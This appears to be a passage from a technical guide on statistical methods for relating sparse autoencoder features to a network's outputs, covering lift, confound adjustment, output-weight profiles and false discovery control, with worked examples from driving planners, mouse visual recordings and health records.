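Plotting only $a_b$ can hide differences in how often and how strongly features fire. A feature that fires on 10% of a bin with an average strength of 2 has the same $a_b$, 0.2, as one that fires on 40% with an average strength of 0.5. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separately reports how many molecules activate each feature, how strongly they do so on average, and how much the strength varies. It calculates these over a whole dataset, but they can also be calculated for each bin.

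When the examples are frames from a recording, the firing rate also doesn't show how the firings are spread over time. Four hundred firings could come from 400 different drives, or from eight drives in which the feature stayed on for 50 frames each. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a comparison of robot models, describes each feature by the share of episodes it appears in, how many times it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. The share of episodes is especially useful here because a feature that appears in only eight drives may reflect something peculiar to those drives.

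### Two shares and the lift that connects them

Two percentages can describe how a feature relates to a bin. The first is the share of the feature's firings that fall in the bin, which indicates what output to expect when the feature fires. The second is the firing rate $r_b$, the share of the bin on which the feature fires, which indicates how likely the feature is to fire at that output. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the same two measures, known as precision and recall, on artificial data, where it treats each SAE feature as a detector for a known underlying feature.

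For example, suppose that of 10,000 cases, 1,000 have low, 8,000 middle and 1,000 high outputs. Feature A fires on 100 low, 800 middle and 100 high cases. Feature B fires on 50 low, 160 middle and 400 high cases.

| | Low | Middle | High | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| **Feature A:** firings | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of its firings | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
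| Firing rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lift | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| **Feature B:** firings | 50 | 160 | 400 | 610 |
| Share of its firings | 8.2% | 26.2% | 65.6% | 100% |
| Firing rate | 5% | 2% | 40% | 6.1% |
| Lift | 0.82 | 0.33 | 6.6 | |

Feature A fires on 10% of the cases in every output bin, so its firing has no association with the output. Looking only at its firings could suggest that it tracks middle outputs, because 80% of them are in the middle bin, but that bin also contains 80% of all cases. Feature B fires on 40% of high-output cases, compared with 6.1% of all cases.

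Lift is the ratio of those last two numbers, and it can be calculated from either percentage:

$$\text{lift}_b = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid b)}{P(\text{fires})} = \frac{P(\text{fires and } b)}{P(\text{fires})\,P(b)} = \frac{P(b \mid \text{fires})}{P(b)}$$

For feature B in the high bin, the left-hand form gives 40% / 6.1% and the right-hand form gives 65.6% / 10%, both of which are about 6.6.

The right-hand form also shows that lift can't exceed $1/P(b)$, because a share of firings can't exceed 100%. In the braking example, the feature for the hardest stops has a lift of 200 in the top equal-width bin but only 4 in the top equal-frequency bin. A lift of 4 is the maximum there because each of the four bins holds a quarter of the scenes. Lifts can therefore be compared between features when the bins are the same, but not between analyses with different bins.

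A feature can have high lift and still not fire on many high-output cases. Feature B, for example, doesn't fire on 60% of them. Lift is also unreliable for rare features. If a feature fires only three times, all in a bin with 10% of the cases, its lift is 10. That would happen by chance for about one in 1,000 such features, so an analyst searching a large dictionary should expect to find a few.

Some studies combine precision and recall into one score, F1. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, use it to measure how well the places where a feature fires match the area of a cyclone:

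$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{firings in the bin}}{\text{all firings} + \text{all cases in the bin}}$$

This works well when the target is rare, as a cyclone is on a global map, but it can be misleading when the bin is common. In the example above, a feature that fires on every case would score 0.89 for the middle bin, while feature B scores only 0.50 for the high bin. Yet the first feature carries no information about the output, as its lift of 1 shows.

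### Profiles from output probabilities

When a network gives a probability for each bin, the analyst can use all of them and not only the most likely bin. If $p_{ib}$ is the probability that the network assigns to bin $b$ on example $i$, the firing rate becomes a weighted average:

$$r_b = \frac{\sum_i p_{ib}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]}{\sum_i p_{ib}}$$

An example with 70% of its probability in one bin and 30% in the next then counts partly towards each.

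Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, built similar profiles from a network's output probabilities. Their network, POYO+, receives recordings of brain activity from mice watching moving stripes and predicts what they saw, with one set of probabilities for eight directions of movement and another for five speeds of flicker. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 192 features on the layer just before the predictions. They then made a 40-cell map for each feature, with one cell for each combination of direction and speed.

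To relate a feature to a cell, they multiplied the probabilities of the cell's direction and speed on each trial, then weighted the trial in proportion to $e^{|z|}$, where $z$ is the feature's activation. A trial with an activation of 5 therefore counted about 150 times as much as one with an activation of zero. They made the final maps from trials on which the network gave one direction or one speed a probability above 0.5.

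The typical SAE feature was active in 40% of the cells, compared with 90% for the typical unit of the original layer. Some of this difference is expected, because TopK forces most features to zero on every trial, whereas the original units are nearly always active to some degree. The weighting also doesn't remove base rates. If a feature had the same activation on every trial, its weighted sum would reproduce how often the network predicts each combination rather than being flat. Dividing the sum by those frequencies would give a quantity like lift.

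The maps also differ from ordinary tuning curves because Freeman and colleagues calculated them from the network's predictions, although they describe the maps as showing which stimuli a feature responds to. The network identified the direction correctly only about 45% of the time (chance would be 12.5%), so a feature's map over predictions may look quite different from its map over what the mice saw.

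### Sampling error and repeated frames

If the examples are independent, a firing rate $r$ measured on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 40%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 11 points with 20. Feature B's rate in the high bin is therefore probably between 37% and 43%. If the bin had contained only 20 cases and the feature had fired on eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 61%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the formula above for small samples.

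The formula fails when a feature never fires in a bin, because it gives an error of zero. A feature that doesn't fire on any of a bin's 20 cases could still have a true firing rate of up to about 14%. For the bins with the fewest cases, which are often the most interesting, a profile should show the interval and the number of cases as well as the rate.

Frames from one episode make the error larger than these figures suggest. Suppose the 1,000 high-output cases are frames from 20 drives, 50 frames from each, and the feature tends to stay on or off for a whole drive. The 50 frames then tell us little more than one frame would. If $m$ is the number of frames per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames from the same episode, the effective sample size is

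$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the standard error of a 40% rate is about 8 points. With $\rho = 1$, they are equivalent to 20, and the standard error is 11 points. The problem is likely to be worst in the extreme bins, because a single emergency stop can produce dozens of consecutive hard-braking frames.

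The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. The analyst draws episodes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keeps every frame from each drawn episode. Some episodes appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates every rate and lift, repeats the process about 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the analyst resampled individual frames instead, frames from every episode would appear in nearly every sample, and the interval would be too narrow. Even with whole episodes, the interval is unreliable for a bin whose frames come from only two or three of them, so the analyst should also report the number of episodes in each bin.

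When Freeman and colleagues tested whether the features could predict the type of neuron recorded, they never split a recording session between the training and test data. But to decide which individual features were significant, they resampled single data points rather than whole sessions. If data points from the same session resemble each other, some of those features may appear significant because of only a few sessions.

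Jin and colleagues use a simpler safeguard. They average a feature's score within each robot attempt before averaging across attempts, so each attempt has equal weight, however many nearby frames it contains. A pooled firing rate gives longer attempts more weight, so the two methods can produce different profiles from the same data. Motzkus and Bernhard likewise kept whole driving logs out of the training data for their probes. They also marked an SAE down if its features revealed which driving scenario a frame came from, since such features may have memorised particular scenarios.

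A statistically significant difference in one bin is weak evidence that a feature is selective. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) calculated the mean activation of SAE features in 56 cell types, which are categories rather than output values. Even after correcting for multiple tests, 99% of the 2,048 features at one layer were associated with at least one cell type. When nearly every feature passes the test, the size of the increase in activation and the shape of the profile matter more than statistical significance.

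### Comparing profiles

Before comparing the shapes of profiles, the analyst has to put them on a common scale, since one feature may fire ten times as often as another. Lift does this by dividing by the firing rate over all cases. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead divides each profile by its plain average, giving it a mean of 1, to compare responses across six experimental settings. For feature B, this gives 0.32, 0.13 and 2.55, compared with lifts of 0.82, 0.33 and 6.6. The shape is the same, but the plain average counts the small high bin as much as the large middle one. With equal-frequency bins, the two methods give identical values.

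**Peak and width.** The simplest summary is the bin with the highest firing rate and the number of bins over which the feature is active. To measure width without choosing a threshold, convert the rates to shares, $q_b = r_b/\sum_c r_c$, and calculate the effective number of bins:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_b q_b^2}$$

The width $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 for a feature that fires in a single bin and equals the total number of bins for a flat profile. For three bins, feature A has a width of 3 and feature B a width of 1.36. Liu and colleagues use the same formula to count how many features share a property of a cyclone. Neuroscientists use a rescaled version, the Treves–Rolls index, which is calculated from $N_{\text{eff}}$ divided by the total number of bins. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) applies this index to the units of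 an artificial network. A profile with two separate narrow peaks can have the same width as one with a single broad peak, so the plot is still needed to tell them apart.

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether activation tends to rise or fall steadily with the output. It replaces each value with its position in the sorted list, so a few extreme outputs can't dominate. But it can miss a feature that fires most in the middle of the range. Suppose five bins each contain 2,000 cases and a feature fires on 5%, 20%, 60%, 20% and 5% of them. The rise in the lower half cancels the fall in the upper half, so the correlation between firing and bin position is zero, although the feature is 12 times as likely to fire in the middle bin as in either end bin. Features that fire at regular intervals along the range, such as the ones for the last digit of a year, would also have correlations near zero.

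Rank correlation also undervalues rare features, even when they are perfectly reliable. If a feature fires on exactly the highest share $p$ of outputs and on no others, its rank correlation with the output is

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

A perfect detector of the top 1% of outputs has a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the output. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as associated with a chemical property if their absolute correlation exceeds 0.4. Applying that cutoff to rank correlations with an output would exclude every perfect detector that fires on fewer than about 5.7% of cases. Most SAE features fire rarely, so this rule could discard many of the features that mark extreme outputs.

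Tiling can lower correlations too. Motzkus and Bernhard took the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction, found the single feature that correlated best with each, and averaged the correlations. With 64 features active at a time, the average was 0.85 for an SAE with 256 features and 0.80 for one with 1,024. They think the larger SAE spread the same information over more features. Speed, acceleration and route instruction are inputs, but tiling would affect correlations with outputs in the same way.

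**Mutual information.** This measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the feature fires, whatever the shape of the profile:

$$I = \sum_{f \in \{0,1\}} \sum_b P(f,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(f,b)}{P(f)\,P(b)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. When $f=1$, the fraction inside the logarithm is the lift, so mutual information summarises the lifts for firing and not firing across all bins. The mutual information is 0.16 bits for the mid-range feature above, about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether that feature fires. It is zero for feature A and 0.09 bits for feature B.

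Mutual information doesn't show where the association lies or its direction, and estimates from small samples tend to be too high. For an unrelated feature, the estimate averages about $(B-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits, where $B$ is the number of bins and $n$ the number of independent cases. With 20 bins and 500 cases, that is 0.027 bits from chance alone.

**Similarity between two profiles.** The measures so far compare a feature with the output. To compare two features with each other, the analyst can treat their profiles $r$ and $s$ as vectors and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

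$$\cos(r,s) = \frac{\sum_b r_b s_b}{\sqrt{\sum_b r_b^2}\sqrt{\sum_b s_b^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between two profiles is usually well above zero because firing rates are never negative. It is 0.67 for features A and B, even though one is flat and the other has a strong peak. Subtracting each profile's mean first turns the cosine into a Pearson correlation, which separates different shapes better. But the correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat profile and mostly reflects noise for a nearly flat one, so flat profiles should be removed before computing it.

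The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares profiles after converting them to shares, $q$ and $t$, that add up to 1. With $m = (q+t)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(q,t) = \frac12\sum_b q_b\log_2\frac{q_b}{m_b} + \frac12\sum_b t_b\log_2\frac{t_b}{m_b}$$

The distance between two profiles is 0 when their shapes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The shares must be computed from firing rates rather than raw firing counts, because with raw counts any two features unrelated to the output would both follow the distribution of the data and look like a matching pair of middle-output features.

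None of these three measures accounts for the order of the bins. If three features fire only in the first, second and tenth bins respectively, every pair has a divergence of 1, even though the first two bins are adjacent. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one profile would have to shift along the range to match the other, is 1 bin for the features in the first and second bins and 9 for those in the first and tenth. It is a better choice when many features each cover a narrow part of the range and together span it.

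| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and width | Describing a profile with one peak | Hides second peaks |
| Rank correlation with the output | Steady rises and falls | Misses mid-range peaks and undervalues rare features |
| Mutual information with the output | Associations of any shape | Doesn't show where the association is |
| Cosine or correlation between profiles | Finding features with similar shapes | Unhelpful for nearly flat profiles |
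| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Comparing shapes regardless of firing rate | Ignores the order of the bins |

### Three ways of grouping features

The quickest way to group features is by **preferred bin**, the bin where a feature's firing rate is highest. This helps in choosing features for follow-up experiments. Freeman and colleagues used their maps to pick the features most active for stripes at 0°. Ablating these features made the network much worse at recognising 0° but had little effect on other directions, and this held across 12 separately trained SAEs. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) similarly finds the preferred orientation of each unit in an artificial model of the mouse visual system, then measures the unit's other responses at that orientation.

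The method assigns every feature to the bin where it activates most often, even if the feature has no association with the output. With real data, feature A's three rates would differ slightly by chance, and the method would place it in the bin with the highest rate. Requiring the lower end of the lift's confidence interval to exceed 1 removes most such cases. A feature whose peak lies near the edge of a bin may still change groups if the bin edges move.

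Clustering features by their whole profiles keeps information that a preferred bin discards, such as width and second peaks. Freeman and colleagues removed nearly silent features, standardised the 40-cell maps and used the UMAP algorithm to place similar maps close together on a plane. They then used another algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find dense groups of at least five features. One group of 14 features responded almost entirely to stripes moving at 270°, at various speeds.

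UMAP distorts distances and can make a continuous spread of profiles look like separate clumps. With a few hundred features, it is safer to cluster the profiles directly by the distances between them, repeat the clustering on resampled episodes, and keep only the groups that recur. If the profiles form a smooth series along the output range, any division into groups is somewhat arbitrary, and sorting the features by the output value at which they peak describes them better.

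Both of these methods group features by where they are active, so they separate features that tile the same quantity.

Grouping by **co-activation** puts together features that fire on the same examples, without using the output. Gagvani and colleagues formed their clusters this way, including the 36 features associated with braking and left turns. Because the output played no part in forming the groups, a clear output profile is more informative here than in a group chosen for its profile. Motzkus and Bernhard also grouped features by their activations and found several features that responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

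A common measure of co-activation is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two features' firings:

$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both fire}) - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the features' overall firing rates. It finds features that fire together, but it is poor at finding tiles that avoid each other. Two features that each fire on 5% of examples and never together have a $\phi$ of only −0.05, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship at all.

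Bhalla and colleagues tried to solve this with an Ising model, borrowed from physics. It gives each feature $i$ a state $s_i$ of +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and assigns each combination of states a probability:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ means that the two features tend not to fire together, as happens when they cover different ranges of the same quantity. The researchers therefore treated strong links of either sign as evidence that features belong in the same group.

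Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on features for colours, days of the week and temperatures in a language model. The Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three groups most clearly. The correlation of activation strengths and the similarity of the features' directions did not separate them. The test used only three features from each group, so it is a weak basis for ranking the methods in general. They also warn that grouping features after training is unreliable when features respond to several things at once.

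Co-activation of any kind can also reflect which things occur together in the data, such as red lights and cars ahead. Two features with high co-activation but different output profiles probably respond to different things. For a group whose features cover different parts of a quantity's range, it also helps to calculate the share of examples in each bin on which at least one feature fires. This share can be high across the whole range even when every profile is narrow.

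If the analyst groups features by their output profiles, measuring the groups on the same data will exaggerate how well they match the output. The analyst can avoid this by forming the groups on half of the episodes and measuring their profiles on the other half.

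## Separating output tracking from patterns in the data

Lift corrects for how common each output is, but not for other things the examples in a bin share. Suppose a driving planner produces 10,000 outputs, and feature C fires on 40% of night scenes and no day scenes, regardless of the output.

| | Low | Middle | High | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night scenes | 750 | 1,000 | 125 | 1,875 |
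| Day scenes | 250 | 7,000 | 875 | 8,125 |
| Firings of feature C | 300 | 400 | 50 | 750 |
| Firing rate, all scenes | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Lift | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | |
| Firing rate, night scenes only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Feature C has a lift of 4 in the low bin because three quarters of the low outputs come from night scenes. Within night scenes, it fires at the same rate in every bin, so its firing reflects the time of day and gives no further information about the output. A larger dataset would make the lift estimate more precise but would not remove this confound.

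### Holding input factors fixed

The most direct remedy is stratification, which means calculating the profile separately within groups of examples that share an input factor. To combine the groups into one profile, the analyst works out how many firings each bin would contain if only the group mattered. If $n_{bg}$ is the number of examples from group $g$ in bin $b$, and $r_g$ is the feature's firing rate in that group across all outputs, then

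$$\text{adjusted lift}_b = \frac{\text{firings in bin } b}{\sum_g n_{bg}\, r_g}$$

For feature C in the low bin, the expected number of firings is 750 × 0.4 + 250 × 0 = 300. The actual number is also 300, so the adjusted lift is 1. Opposite patterns in different groups can cancel in the adjusted lift. If a feature fires more at high outputs by night and less at high outputs by day, its adjusted lift may be close to 1 everywhere, so plotting each group separately is also useful.

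Reweighting instead gives every bin the same mix of groups. An example from group $g$ in bin $b$ gets the weight $P(g)/P(g \mid b)$, the group's share of all examples divided by its share of the bin. Night scenes make up 18.75% of the data and 75% of the low outputs, so a night scene in the low bin counts as 0.25 of an example and a day scene as 3.25. Feature C's reweighted firing rate is then 7.5% in every bin. The low bin's estimate becomes less precise, because 250 day scenes now carry most of the weight. Its 1,000 scenes have an effective sample size of only about 372 by Kish's formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

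Matching suits factors that are hard to divide into groups, such as speed or age. For each low-output example, the analyst finds a higher-output example with similar inputs and compares how often the feature fires in each set. Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, used matched pairs as controls for steering. They trained a network on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict missing diagnoses in a person's history. For each feature they steered, they matched 128 people who had the relevant diagnosis with 128 who didn't, requiring similar ages, dates and lengths of history. They chose the pairs without looking at feature activations or the network's scores.

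Antal and colleagues also used a close relative of the adjusted lift to build an atlas of 7,712 SAE features. A feature that fires on a diagnosis will appear alongside the ages and other illnesses typical of people with that diagnosis, even if it responds to nothing else. So for any property, such as age, they compared the observed distribution of the feature's activation, $P(b)$, with an expected one:

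$$Q(b) = \sum_t \pi_t B_t(b), \qquad \text{distance} = \frac12\sum_b |P(b) - Q(b)|$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on diagnosis $t$, and $B_t(b)$ is the share of that diagnosis that usually falls in bin $b$. They applied this to clinical context rather than to the network's output, but the arithmetic is the same. With night and day in place of diagnoses, feature C's expected shares are 40%, 53.3% and 6.7%. These match its observed shares exactly, so the distance is 0, compared with 0.30 if we ignore the time of day. When the analyst counts firings instead of adding up activations, $P(b)/Q(b)$ is the adjusted lift.

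A small sample will differ somewhat from the base rates by chance. If the base rates are 10%, 80% and 10%, a feature that fires at random will have an average distance from them of 0.12 if it fires ten times and 0.013 if it fires 1,000 times. Antal and colleagues subtract the distance expected by chance, although their formula treats repeated events from one person as independent.

One feature fired on reflux disease, and 99.6% of its activation came from people who also had a record of gastritis or duodenitis. The expected share was 31.2%, so the feature responded to more than reflux. Another feature fired almost entirely on self-reported diagnoses and mostly on those dated 1 July, probably because the records use that date when the real one is missing. When the date was changed to 15 June, the feature stopped firing in every case. An association can therefore remain after careful adjustment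 and still reflect how people recorded the data.

An association may also hold only in certain drives, cities or hospitals. To check this, the analyst chooses the features and bins using some of these groups and measures the association in others. Antal and colleagues assigned each person to training, validation or testing, and kept that split when fitting the network, the SAE and the rules that describe each feature. When each group is a single object, as in some forecasting and astronomy data, a correlation across all objects can differ from the correlation within each one.

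To test for chance while holding a factor fixed, the analyst can shuffle the outputs within groups. Night scenes exchange outputs only with other night scenes, and day scenes only with day scenes. After each shuffle the analyst recalculates the lift, and the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a lift at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

If the analyst shuffled feature C's outputs across all scenes, most lifts in the low bin would fall between 0.8 and 1.2, and the real value of 4 would look far above chance. If the analyst shuffled them only within the groups, most lifts would fall between 3.7 and 4.3, so 4 is unremarkable. If neighbouring frames resemble each other, the analyst should swap whole sequences of outputs between drives, because shuffling single frames understates how much the lift can vary by chance.

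These methods correct for a factor only as finely as the groups divide it. "Night" covers both dusk and midnight, so a feature for darkness could still correlate with the output within that group. Finer groups soon contain too little data. Five yes-or-no factors and ten output bins create 320 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 examples averages about 31 per cell. A regression that predicts firing from all the factors and the output together needs less data, but it relies on assumptions about how the factors combine.

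### When the input factor drives the output

Controls can also hide a feature that the network uses. For example, if a feature fires on every red light and makes the planner brake, controlling for red lights can hide its effect. Controlling for whether a solution is complete causes the same problem in networks that score answers.

It helps to calculate how much of the feature's variation remains inside the groups:

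$$\frac{\sum_g P(g)\, r_g(1-r_g)}{r(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the overall firing rate. For feature C this is 65%, because the feature fires on some night scenes and not on others. There was plenty of opportunity to find an association within night scenes, so its absence is informative. For a feature that fires on every red light and nowhere else, the figure is zero.

It is best to report the profile with and without the adjustment, and to use ablation or steering to test whether a red light causes braking through the feature or by another route. The analyst should also not hold fixed anything calculated from the output, such as the planned stopping distance, because doing so removes most of the variation in the output.

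### Scenes where the network is wrong

We can tell whether a feature tracks the plan or what the human driver did only by examining the planner's errors. This check is general statistical practice rather than an established SAE method. The table shows two invented features on 10,000 scenes.

| Who brakes hard | Scenes | Firing rate of a feature that follows the plan | Firing rate of a feature that follows the driver |
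|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 80% | 80% |
| Planner only | 100 | 75% | 10% |
| Driver only | 100 | 10% | 75% |
| Neither | 8,900 | 2% | 2% |

The features fire on 79.5% and 73% of all scenes with planned hard braking, so their ordinary profiles look much alike. Only the 200 scenes in the middle rows distinguish the two features.

With a continuous output, the analyst should compare examples that have the same true value but different predictions. Splitting the data into overestimates and underestimates does not control for the true value, because predictions are usually less extreme than true values, which makes underestimates more common where the true value is high. The analyst can also regress the feature's activation on both the prediction and the true value, but this needs a lot of data when the network is accurate, because the two are then highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95,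 the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as with no correlation.

A planner's errors are more common in some scenes than in others. It may brake for a shadow that resembles a pedestrian, and a feature for dark shapes on the road will then appear to track the planner's output, although it represents something in the image. Noise in the recorded truth can also make a feature appear to track the output. If the braking sensor is unreliable, a feature that tracks the car's real deceleration may agree better with the planner's output than with the sensor.

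### Deriving the output-weight profile

The network's weights provide evidence that does not depend on which examples are common. The simplest case is a linear output head, where the network computes its output from the hidden vector as $y = w \cdot x + c$, with weights $w$ and a constant $c$. Writing $x$ as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$ gives

$$y = (w\cdot b + c) + \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot e$$

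Feature $i$ adds its activation times $w \cdot d_i$ to the output. If $w \cdot d_i$ is 0.2 and the activation is 3, the feature raises the output by 0.6, and ablating it lowers the output by the same amount. The last term is the part of the output that the SAE's features don't explain. It can matter even when the reconstruction error looks tiny. For example, Jin and colleagues found that accurate reconstructions ruined a robot's movements.

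When the head gives a probability for each bin, bin $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the feature's direct effect on that bin's score is

$$v_{ik} = w_k \cdot d_i$$

These values, one for each bin, form the output-weight profile. The head turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every entry of the profile therefore doesn't change the probabilities, so the analyst can subtract the profile's mean before plotting it.

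A profile does not translate into a fixed change in the prediction. If the network currently assigns probability $p_k$ to bin $k$, whose mean value is $\mu_k$, then a small increase in the feature's activation changes the average prediction $\hat y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k p_k(\mu_k - \hat y)(v_{ik} - \bar v_i), \qquad \bar v_i = \sum_k p_k v_{ik}$$

A feature's effect on the prediction, per unit of activation, is the covariance between the bins' values and the feature's profile under the current probabilities. Suppose three bins have values 10, 30 and 50, and a feature supports only the middle one, with a profile of (0, 1, 0). If the network assigns the bins probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the prediction is 22 and the feature raises it by 3.2 per unit of activation. If the probabilities are 10%, 40% and 50%, the prediction is 38 and the feature lowers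 it by 3.2. The average effect over both cases is zero, although the feature clearly changes the prediction in each.

Antal and colleagues used the same algebra, which they call decoder folding, on a classifier for treatment-resistant depression. The classifier took the SAE's reconstructions as its input, so the calculation had no error term. The folded weights reproduced the classifier's scores for all 14,905 people to within 0.00001. Raw weights depend on the scale of each feature's activation, so the researchers multiplied each weight by the standard deviation of its feature's activation before ranking the weights.

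Two features with large weights can still contribute almost nothing to the score if they always fire together with equal strength and their weights nearly cancel, as 5 and −4.9 do. Antal and colleagues therefore grouped features with highly correlated activations and kept a group only if its contributions did not largely cancel out, either within the group or against the rest of the score. The ten features they displayed included ones for anxiety, a history of back pain, records from general practice, and diagnoses dated 1997–2005. The score thus depended partly on how and when doctors recorded illnesses.

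A feature's activation profile and output-weight profile can differ. Feature C could have a lift of 4 at low outputs but output weights near zero, which would mean it accompanies low outputs without directly producing them. A feature could also fire mostly at low outputs but push the prediction up, for example by keeping a planner that is already braking from braking harder.

### Early layers, normalisation and nonlinear heads

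The derivation assumes that the hidden vector goes straight to a linear head. In earlier layers, a feature can also affect the output through the layers that follow. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared feature directions with the output weights of three language models. They looked for features whose ten highest-weighted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and whose weights were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers met these conditions, but over half did in the last layer. Many early features instead matched coherent sets of input tokens. For a network with output bins, a similar check would be whether a feature's largest weights fall in neighbouring bins.

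Some features act mainly by changing how the next layer combines information. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that strongly influence attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In the median pair at every layer tested, removing such a feature changed how its position distributed attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature did. A feature like this could affect the output a lot even if its output-weight profile were flat. Weights can also understate a quantity that the SAE divides among several features, because each feature's weights reflect only its part.

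Normalisation makes a feature's contribution harder to isolate, even in the last layer. Many networks rescale the hidden vector just before the head. If they divide it by its length, feature $i$ contributes $z_i(w\cdot d_i)/\|x\|$, which depends on every other active feature. As an approximation, Liu and Deng normalise each direction separately. For attention scores, they found that this ranked features in a similar order to using no normalisation, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.99. This supports the approximation only indirectly, because neither version uses the length of the full hidden vector.

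Their ablations provide better evidence that the weights predict real effects. They removed features with coherent output tokens and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 across the layers tested, compared with at most 0.13 for other features with directions of similar length. The comparison favours the selected features because the researchers tested each one where it was most active, while the other feature only had to be active there, and because they measured the selected feature's own top token. The gap remained large, however, when they measured changes across the whole vocabulary.

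With a nonlinear head, or several layers between the SAE and the output, gradient attribution replaces the fixed weights $w$ with the gradient of the output at the current hidden vector:

$$A_i(x) = z_i\; d_i\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

$A_i(x)$ estimates the ablation effect $\Delta_i(x)$, and the estimate is exact for a linear head. One backward pass gives the values for all features, whereas ablating each of a planner's 384 features would take up to 384 further runs per scene. Averaging $A_i(x)$ within each output bin shows where in the range the feature contributes, which fixed weights can't show.

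The gradient estimate fails when the output no longer responds to small changes in the activations. Suppose the output is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. The gradient is zero, so neither feature seems to matter, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. Ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input, assign 0.5 to each feature if the path raises both from zero together. These values depend on the baseline, so it is sensible to check a sample of features by ablating them, alone and in groups.

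### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues turned the distinction between reflecting the input and affecting the output into two scores. Both begin with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours according to the output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear among those 20. For the output score, the researchers gave the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), added ten times the largest feature activation to the feature, and compared

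$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

before and after. Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, while a feature for "hair" in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

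Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the results on a steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. This was about a threefold improvement over the SAE results that the benchmark's developers had reported, but the filter accounts for only part of it because the unfiltered results were already higher than theirs.

The output score is easy to apply to a network with output bins. The analyst amplifies a feature and measures how much probability moves into the bins its weights raise most. The input score doesn't apply to a network that turns images into steering commands, because the network's inputs and outputs share no vocabulary.

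### Testing thousands of features

Suppose none of an SAE's 16,384 features is related to the output. If the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about 819 will pass by chance. In a real dictionary of this size where 1,200 features pass, up to about two thirds of them could be false discoveries. Testing every feature in every output bin would produce even more false positives.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those the analyst reports. With $m$ tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

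$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ findings. If $q$ is 0.1, the false discovery rate is at most 10%, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Antal and colleagues used this procedure to relate thousands of features to 12,778 genetic variants.

Shuffling gives only coarse p-values. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/1,001, so for 16,384 features and $q = 0.1$, no feature can pass unless at least 164 of them reach that minimum. Studies of large dictionaries need many more shuffles, or a smaller set of features that the analyst chose beforehand.

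These corrections address only chance associations. Feature C would pass any of them if its p-value came from shuffling across all scenes, because its association with low outputs is real. The p-values need to come from shuffling within groups, or from a model that includes the input factors.

### Knockoffs

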